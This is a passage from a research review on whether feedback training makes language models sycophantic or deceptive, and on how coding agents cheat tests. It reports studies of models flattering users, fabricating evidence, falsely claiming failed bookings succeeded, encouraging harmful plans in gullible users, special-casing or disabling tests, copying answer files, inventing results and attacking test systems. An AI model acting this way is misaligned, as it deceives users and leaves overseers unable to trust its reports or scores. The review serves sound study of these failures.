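OpenAI doesn't say what the primary reward signal consisted of. If it included human judgements, then one kind of human feedback had been restraining the flattery that another kind encouraged. Even if it didn't, reinforcement learning as such was not making GPT-4o this sycophantic before April. The model became this sycophantic when OpenAI changed which reward signals it used and how much weight each had.

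### Did models flatter people before anyone rated them?

A language model might learn to agree with people without any rater making a mistake. It might imitate text in which people agree with each other, or it might learn to play an assistant, a polite and helpful character who seldom contradicts anyone.

The earliest evidence for this came from Anthropic, six months after Yudkowsky's list. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave models a short biography of a user who stated an opinion, then a two-choice question on the same subject. Larger models chose the answer that matched the user's opinion much more often than smaller ones. The amount of RLHF made little difference, and the pattern appeared even in models with none. The paper suggests this is because internet text contains many conversations between people who already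 share a view.

The result did not carry over to OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining only. The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on them in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023). They sided with the user about 53–57% of the time, depending on the model and the wording, when 50% would be neutral. Size made no clear difference. Two of OpenAI's later, tuned models did agree with users strongly. Some readers wondered whether Anthropic's "zero RLHF" models had received some other tuning, but Perez replied that they had not.

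Researchers can now track how a model changes during training, because a few developers publish a copy from each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three open model families in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They compared the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (where it learns to imitate good answers), the model after preference training, and the final release. One test measured how often a model dropped a correct maths or medical answer under increasingly forceful rebuttals. Another used the opinion questions from Perez and colleagues. The third scored replies to personal problems for flattering habits, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

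| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
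| Flattery in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those rises were in OLMo 3, so the effect may depend on the training recipe. OLMo 3's biggest rise after fine-tuning, 11.7 points on the opinion questions, came from a final round of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Raters' taste for flattery was not part of the reward in that round, which is evidence against tracing sycophancy to raters alone.

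The training data provides some evidence for the idea of an agreeable character. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that tracks agreement with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, and datasets about personas tended to score high. The data also shows raters' bias, since answers marked as preferred scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three families.

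This is strong evidence about those three recipes but weaker evidence about commercial assistants. The models are small, and their developers trained them directly on preference pairs, so the study didn't test the classic recipe, which uses a separate reward model. Many of the fine-tuning examples also came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training. An open model could therefore have picked up rater bias by imitating an assistant that had learned it from ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

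Part of the disagreement about base models comes from using "sycophancy" for different behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They either put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question or objected after the model answered.

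Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training changed the size of these effects but mostly kept their order. But when faced with a bare objection, the base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. After further training, every model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model had, and most of the released models did so on over half of the questions where they had been least certain.

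Yang and colleagues' base models dropped correct answers at high rates, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies challenged their models differently. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals escalated to arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues objected without giving a reason. A model that treats text in its prompt as evidence could well change its answer in response to arguments and citations but not to a bare objection.

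Models therefore seem to learn to cave to a bare objection after pretraining, but not necessarily from raters. In both model families with intermediate checkpoints, the behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

### How much of item 20 this supports

Rater error is the best-supported explanation for sycophancy. In both Anthropic's comparison data and experiments with users, people rate agreement more highly than accuracy alone would justify, and this bias is consistent enough that more ratings wouldn't remove it. But the claim has limits, because independent raters still chose the truthful response in most direct comparisons, and some of what users reward is comfort they actually want.

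The evidence that raters' errors pass to the models is good for reward models, which favour agreement with the user on a substantial share of questions and do worst where human raters also struggle. The evidence is only moderate for assistants, because several of the open models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. The claim could still hold if those models learned sycophancy second-hand from commercial assistants, but so far that is only a possibility.

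The evidence for exploitation is the most mixed. If item 20 is right, flattery should increase as optimisation against biased ratings gets stronger. This probably happened with GPT-4o, and it happened with Claude 2 on some measures. But Claude 2's reward model reduced sycophancy on other measures, and preference training left sycophancy flat or lower in five of the nine open-model comparisons. Rater bias is best seen as one cause among several. It can become the main cause when a developer gives more weight to users' immediate approval, but assistants would probably flatter people to some degree even without rater bias.

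## Does feedback training teach models to fool the people who rate them?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of a trained system tricking its evaluators. The researchers solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

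The robot began with random movements, some of which happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position. Training made those movements more common, and this didn't require the robot to have any information about cameras or raters.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allowed for rater error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The gripper exploited a systematic error instead. In the paper's experiments, collecting new ratings throughout training stopped agents from exploiting the reward model's own mistakes. For example, an agent trained only on early ratings of the video game Pong sometimes learned to rally endlessly without scoring, which a person can see is wrong. New ratings wouldn't have helped much with the gripper, because a person shown more clips of its false grasp would have approved those too.

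The false grasp fooled its raters, who believed something false about the work and would have withdrawn their approval if they had learned the facts. This is different from pleasing raters, who may know exactly what they are getting and still like it.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. They then trained versions of the chatbot that gave this reward no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live product. The small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%, while helpfulness scores fell further as the weight grew. The replies became bubblier, and too much optimisation produced repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending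 Love!" This is good evidence that training exploits users' habits, but giving a heart to an affectionate goodbye is not a factual mistake.

### Testing whether raters approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured directly whether a model fooled people. They had people judge its work on tasks with known answers, both before and after feedback training.

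The first task came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words). The model had to choose between two answers to a question about the passage and argue for its choice. Readers without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

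The researchers used Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They first fine-tuned both models on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards that stood in for human judgement. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

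The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the second task. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests. This crude reward correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and nearly as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

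The human part of the study took 150 hours. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

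| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval in all three set-ups but barely changed how often the models were right. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers or programs that raters judged correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

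The reading models invented evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. One answer about academic publishing included invented economic statistics, which the rater cited as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked out misleading quotations and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Such contradictions had previously exposed many wrong answers.

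The trained programming model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the rater accepted the trained model's program but not the earlier version's, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the earlier version's passed 58.3%.

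Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the results. When the researchers instead rewarded correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Far fewer researchers have run experiments like this one than have measured sycophancy, but these experiments test item 20 more directly. Wen and colleagues' raters could earn money by answering a factual question correctly, so approving a wrong answer was plainly an error rather than a preference for comfort. The experiment also measured how often raters approved wrong work before and after training, which is what the exploitation claim is about.

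### The passages that the model couldn't read

The reading result has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before passing them to the model. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% of the time they didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with no passage.

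This removed most of the quality from the reward, which was described earlier as quality plus bias. The reward model couldn't check an answer against the story, so it could only score how plausible the argument sounded. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer either. In the critics' reruns of the original code, it ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time and arguing for it.

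Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full text of the story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or the original prompts as well as on the missing text.

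The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that people in a hurry can't check long documents, so a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates realistic supervision. They also point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they never told a model to deceive or deliberately rewarded it for deceiving.

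They are right that limited checking is realistic, but a rater with three minutes and a passage can still look something up. Their reward model couldn't look anything up, and a developer who wanted accurate answers would not knowingly train a model on stories with the answers removed. The reading experiment shows what feedback training does when a model can rarely succeed honestly, so it is poor evidence about ordinary feedback training.

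The programming result holds up better. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems short and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. It matters more for item 20 that the reinforcement learning in this task used no human ratings. The reward came from two automated tests chosen to resemble human checking.

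The repaired reading experiment is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human raters. The model made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might have become more convincing. Suppose raters approve 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study, while accuracy rises from 49% to 72%. Approved wrong answers would then fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%, so users would end up with fewer false beliefs even though they would be worse at spotting the model's errors.

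### Picking out the gullible users

Carroll, one of the three critics, had earlier co-led an experiment that found much more extreme behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, which had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

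In one of the four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The chatbot learned to fool them, much as the false grasp fooled its raters, by claiming that the booking had gone through, acting as if it hadn't tried yet, or raising doubts about whether the trip was a good idea.

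In two other settings, the chatbot's behavior was closer to pleasing users. It learned to agree with their political views, however extreme, and to encourage those who wanted support for drug use or violence. In the fourth setting, it learned not to mention the dangers of a harmful activity to users who were undecided about it, because those who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. The researchers concede that this last setup is unrealistic.

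They then made most users in the therapy-like setting sensible. Only a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this without descriptions that stated that these users were gullible.

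A 50-point bias among 2% of raters moves the average preference by one point under Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, but the bias is diluted this way only when the model can't tell the raters apart. If the conversation reveals who is rating, the model can learn a separate policy for the 2%, where the full 50-point bias applies. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about which annotator will judge it.

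Targeting gullible users also makes the problem harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and any difference disappeared when 2% of users were gullible. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

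The experiment shows that a fairly simple training method will find a small exploitable group if one exists. It can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the gullible users' weaknesses into the simulation.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The false grasp and the fake booking both happened because the rater couldn't see everything that mattered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes a rater who doesn't favour flattery, considers what might have happened given what they saw, and rates the work by its average value across those possibilities. Training then maximises how good the work looks to that rater.

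In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. If the installation fails, the assistant can let the error appear or use a command that hides it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and leaving the computer alone 0. A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant did nothing or hid a failure. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, they value the silent log at −0.6, far above the −5 for a visible error. Hiding the error gets a better rating than showing it as long as the rater puts that chance below five in six, or about 83%.

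An extremely suspicious rater creates a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation prints no message by default, and a rater who distrusts silence pushes the assistant to produce long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read. They call this overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to make a good impression. They call the first problem deceptive inflation, meaning that the rater overestimates the work more than they would have overestimated the best available behaviour. They prove that if no available behaviour is both truly best and best-looking to the rater, training to the optimum must produce at least one of these faults.

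The theorem broadens the first part of item 20, because even careful raters make systematic errors when they can't see all the evidence. It may also explain why the white lines worked in 2017, since the lines gave raters the missing information about depth.

### How far the evidence reaches

Two more experiments from 2025 support the same conclusion. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models as shopping advisers, with a larger Llama model playing the customer. Only the adviser could see the products' features. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the customers' benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One adviser claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the simulated customers learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it, training improved both satisfaction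 and benefit, as one would expect from Lang and colleagues' theory.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that feedback training raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% and increased four kinds of misleading language. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and in paltering (using true statements to mislead). These measurements don't show how many readers formed a false belief.

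There are few good replications. The closest attempt to repeat Wen and colleagues' work contradicted part of it, and nobody appears to have rerun the human study with the errors fixed. The newer experiments that measure fooling rely heavily on simulated raters. Meta's large test with real users measured heart reactions, not whether users were fooled.

Most of the models were also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and old by late 2026 standards. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still modest. It isn't clear whether larger models would mislead raters more or less. A more capable model can earn approval honestly on more tasks, as the repaired reading experiment suggests, but it can also argue more convincingly for a wrong answer. Greater ability doesn't help a model earn approval honestly when the honest reply is unwelcome,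 as when a flight can't be booked and the user will mark the chatbot down for admitting it.

The time limits probably made Wen and colleagues' raters easier to fool. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a whole QuALITY passage, and the raters had three. But the researchers point out that people who supply ratings to public websites may spend only a minute on each, so three minutes isn't unusually short. More time or help from AI critics might have closed much of the gap, but the study didn't vary either.

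Commercial developers also use better rewards than these experiments did, because they combine several signals and the correct information in one can outweigh the errors in another. For example, an invented quotation is much less likely to score well with a reward model that is given the passage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that feedback training can teach a model to fool people when the rater can't check the work and a convincing falsehood gets a higher reward than honesty. But they provide little evidence of how often both conditions hold when a large developer trains a model for release.

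## What have coding agents done to get high scores?

Wen and colleagues' raters had ten minutes to judge each program and often approved incorrect ones. Developers rely heavily on automated tests to train and score coding agents because tests run in seconds and their results don't depend on how convincing the code looks. Agents have still found ways to pass tests without completing the task, though a gap in a test may not count as a human rater's error.

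### How tests train and score an agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that lets the model act. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The model reads the task and requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another action.

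Developers usually build training tasks from the history of public software projects. They find an old bug report and the change that fixed it, then reset a copy of the project to the moment before the fix. The agent gets the code and the bug report. When it finishes, the developers run hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and they reward the agent if its version passes.

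SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, scores finished models in the same way, so a loophole can inflate a model's score during evaluation as well as change its behaviour during training. A pass in training makes everything the agent did in that attempt more likely to recur, whether it fixed the bug itself or found the fix in a neighbouring folder.

### Four kinds of cheating

An agent that special-cases the tests writes code that works only for the tested inputs, like the Fibonacci program that looks up three stored answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists the cues such code may depend on, including sample inputs, expected strings and the names of test files.

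Agents can also alter the scoring. They may weaken a test, mark it to be skipped, or replace the expected output with their own program's output. If the task is to make a program faster, they can change how the speed is measured. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) quotes an agent that planned to do this because it was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

Agents can often look up the answer because somebody fixed the bug years ago. The fix may be on a website, in a later version of the project or in a file the task's builders left behind. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers nearby and copied them in two steps.

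The last kind is overstating success. Another of Thaman's tasks required training a machine-learning model and reporting its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not train a model. It made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the model.

Looking up the answer is the hardest of these to classify. A programmer who finds that a colleague has already fixed a bug should use the fix. Looking up a fix becomes cheating when the task is meant to test whether the agent can write it, or when the rules forbid looking. Gui treats a routine look through a project's history as honest work, and allows an agent to reproduce a fix it remembers from its training text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a shortcut as cheating if it is outside the task's scope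 or the task's rules prohibit it.

### Telling agents not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published the results of adding different instructions to a task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's table of results. Rogero wrote the report for MIRI, which has argued for years that failures like reward hacking are dangerous, but most of the report's findings come from other organisations.

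| Instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original task | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The 95% figure doesn't show that asking for the intended methods backfired. If METR ran each version 20 times, as the round numbers suggest, 80% and 95% differ by only three runs. But none of the instructions removed most of the cheating. The task was also unusually tempting, given the starting rate of 80%, so the figures are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in general.

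*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reports a similar result from four other scenarios. Of the five models tested, o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to.

More specific prohibitions may work better. Gui cites audits of several open models in which naming the forbidden routes in the prompt reduced attempts to use them. Perhaps some agents don't classify looking up a fix as cheating until the instructions say so. This is consistent with AISI's finding that models, when asked about their cheating afterwards, described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted. AISI thinks the models may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed.

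AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead, so misunderstanding can't explain every case. In the cheating episodes where the model's written reasoning was available, Thaman found an explicit justification 72% of the time, typically that the shortcut was a sensible way to save time.

### When the honest route is hard or missing

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids arguments about what counts as cheating by using tasks that cannot be passed honestly, because the tests contradict the written description. In an invented example, the description specifies a list in ascending order while a test requires descending order. An agent that follows the description fails, so any pass means the agent prioritized passing the test over following the description.

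Leading models frequently cheated on these tasks. The tasks cleanly measure what agents do when no honest solution can earn the reward, but most real tasks have one. An agent might also conclude in good faith that the test is right and the description is out of date, unless the instructions make clear which takes priority.

Thaman tested the more ordinary case with a benchmark that gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek realistic multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, but shortcuts were also available, much as they are in public benchmarks. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman used software rules to flag cheating from the record of each agent's actions. He checked 50 of the flagged runs by hand and agreed that 47 involved cheating. He found no missed cases among 50 unflagged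 runs.

Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Thaman then made the tasks harder by adding data, decoys and tighter limits, but no new shortcuts. A typical honest solution now took 23 actions instead of 12, and the cheating rate rose for all 13 models. It rose to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 19.6% for o3, 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two Claude increases are too small to be reliable individually, but a rise in all 13 models is unlikely to be chance.

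Agents also cheated more when they couldn't check their own work. Thaman linked the steps into chains of up to seven. Cheating rose sharply at five steps, and the fifth step was the first scored on data the agent couldn't see. A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to make errors such as losing track of the task, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of being unable to check the work, but the jump occurred in all four families of tasks.

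In November 2026, Gui reported the same link with difficulty on 20 tasks that don't appear in public benchmarks. The tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui tested eight models from Chinese developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and ran each model three times on each task. Gui also cut off network access and removed every later version of the code.

Nearly every model searched for the answer even though it wasn't there. The agents typically began with an honest attempt and started searching when it stalled. No agent searched on two of the 20 tasks, both of them simple: correcting a malformed email address and adding a missing label for an image format. In one run on a harder task, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to download the current version of the project, failed, searched the local copy for later changes, failed again, and then worked out a fix from the code.

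Gui records which kinds of search appeared for each model and task, but not in what percentage of runs, and some of the categories are broad. For example, listing the installed software counts towards the most severe category, though Gui concedes that in one task, which involved a build failure, this was more likely ordinary engineering. The study is good evidence that models still search when the answer is missing, but it doesn't establish how common deliberate cheating is.

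### What cheating does to a score

Cheating made one recent model almost impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same set of runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
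|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The middle estimate is uncertain because discarding the cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model tested with the same harness. How cheating is treated also affects the ranking of models, since Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

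Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a similar problem in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. Rogero reports that Cursor had a language model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model judged that the agent had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful runs, though a leaderboard would count those as solved bugs.

In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. It cheats if it goes outside the permitted target, for instance by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the system that runs the test. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives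 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

AISI used a language model to find these attempts and may have missed some, so it treats the rates as lower bounds. Its staff also read transcripts before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated those results.

### Cheating outside tests

All of these agents were taking tests, which are artificial situations. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, instead examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. It looked for agents misrepresenting success and evading monitoring or review. Each behaviour occurred in a severe form in around 2% of sessions (about 170). In some of these cases, agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned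 that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

No benchmark score was at stake in these sessions, so an agent gains nothing by disabling a customer's failing test. The behaviour therefore looks more like a habit carried over from training than a calculated attempt to win something. But Transluce observed finished agents and didn't trace the behaviour to any particular training reward. Some of it could come from imitating programmers, who also disable inconvenient tests.

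### Why the rates can't be compared

The published percentages measure different things, so comparing them does not show that cheating fell from 80% to 2% in a year, or that one model is thirty times as dishonest as another.

| Measurement | Rate | Percentage of what? | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2025 | 70–95% | Runs under five prompts | Reward hacking on a tempting task |
| Thaman | 0–13.9% | Separately scored steps | Cheating where an honest solution existed |
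| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | Successful runs only | Retrieving a known fix |
| AISI, GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | All runs | Attempts, including failed ones |
| Transluce | About 2% for each behaviour | Real user sessions | Severe cases only |

The choice of denominator alone can greatly change the reported cheating rate. If an agent solved 60% of its tasks and retrieved the fix in 63% of those, it would have cheated successfully in 38% of all runs. Including failed attempts to cheat, as AISI does, would raise that 38%.

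How often models cheat depends partly on the opportunities their environment gives them. The 13 models Thaman tested cheated in 6.5% of cases on average under ordinary conditions, and the same models cheated in 0.8% after he tightened the environment. Prompts and harnesses also influence cheating, as METR acknowledges in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two studies of Claude Opus 4.8 reached very different results. Cursor's reviewer attributed most of the model's successes to retrieved fixes. Gui found no sign of cheating except on the build-failure task, where the search was probably legitimate, and concluded that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's result, from five months earlier, makes that conclusion doubtful. The blocked network can't fully explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts. But Gui didn't count routine browsing of a project's history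 as cheating, kept the agent in a mode where it could plan but not edit, and used a different harness. Any of these could have lowered the count.

Comparing models within one test is safer, since the tasks and the detector are the same for every model. Cheating rates still vary widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan measured rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

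### Do more capable models cheat more?

Rogero collects mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* found that they generally did, with Claude models as an exception. Cursor found the same, except among GPT models. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheated less. AISI saw no clear trend.

Part of this disagreement may come from how the tests are designed. Impossible tasks tend to make more skilled agents look worse, because skill can't produce an honest pass but can help an agent cheat successfully where a weaker one would try and fail. SpecBench measures the gap between an agent's scores on tests it can see and tests it can't. This tends to make more skilled agents look better, because they can close the gap by writing code that works, even if they are just as willing to cheat.

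Thaman found little connection between skill and cheating. Across his 13 models, the correlation between success rate and cheating rate is about 0.26. The two most successful models, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, completed 88.5% and 87.9% of the tasks, but one never cheated on the standard versions and the other cheated 11.8% of the time. AISI reasonably concludes that a developer's training methods, including any training meant to prevent cheating, matter a great deal alongside ability.

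The case that capable models cheat in more elaborate ways is stronger. Rogero begins with early systems such as a simulated boat that circled to collect points instead of finishing its race. By March 2026, Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.6 identifying the benchmark its questions came from and looking for the answer key, which it recovered in two runs and failed to recover in sixteen. When a configuration error made one AISI test impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

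These incidents were chosen from the most striking cases, and newer agents have far more tools and internet access than a simulated boat. Even so, a weaker model with the same access couldn't have carried out most of them. Cheating at a constant rate would therefore do more harm as models improve, and AISI holds the same view.

### How training strengthens the habit

Item 20's exploitation claim is about what happens as optimisation continues, so examining only the finished model can't test it. Developers' reports on their own training are more informative.

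The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team trained a coding model. The team knew that some copies of software projects accidentally contained later changes, including the fix the agent was supposed to write. The team reports that "many new ways of reward hacking emerge" in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Rogero adds that when the team blocked certain actions, the agents tried others. The team then strengthened the block, read a sample of runs and judged the cheating "effectively eliminated".

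The timing matters because the same model found more ways to cheat as its training went on. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same leak. Xiaomi trained another model, Qwen3-32B, on projects that still contained the leak, and saw the model earn rewards by looking at future changes. The developers tracked this by counting commands that suggested cheating, a rough method that would also count innocent uses.

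Neither report separates a model's inclination to use shortcuts from its ability to find them. A model that gets better at programming will also get better at finding things on a computer, so it might discover new shortcuts without becoming more inclined to use them. But training then reinforces any shortcut that passes the tests, along with the honest solutions, and a small calculation shows why this can matter most on hard tasks.

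Suppose an agent looks up the answer in 3 out of every 100 attempts, whatever the task. On an easy task, it also solves it honestly 80 times, so 3 of the 83 rewarded attempts are cheats, or about 4%. On a hard task, it succeeds honestly twice, so 3 of the 5 rewarded attempts are cheats, and training mostly reinforces looking up the answer. Gui points out that a model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails. Developers therefore have a reason to train on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where cheats can make up a large share of the successes.

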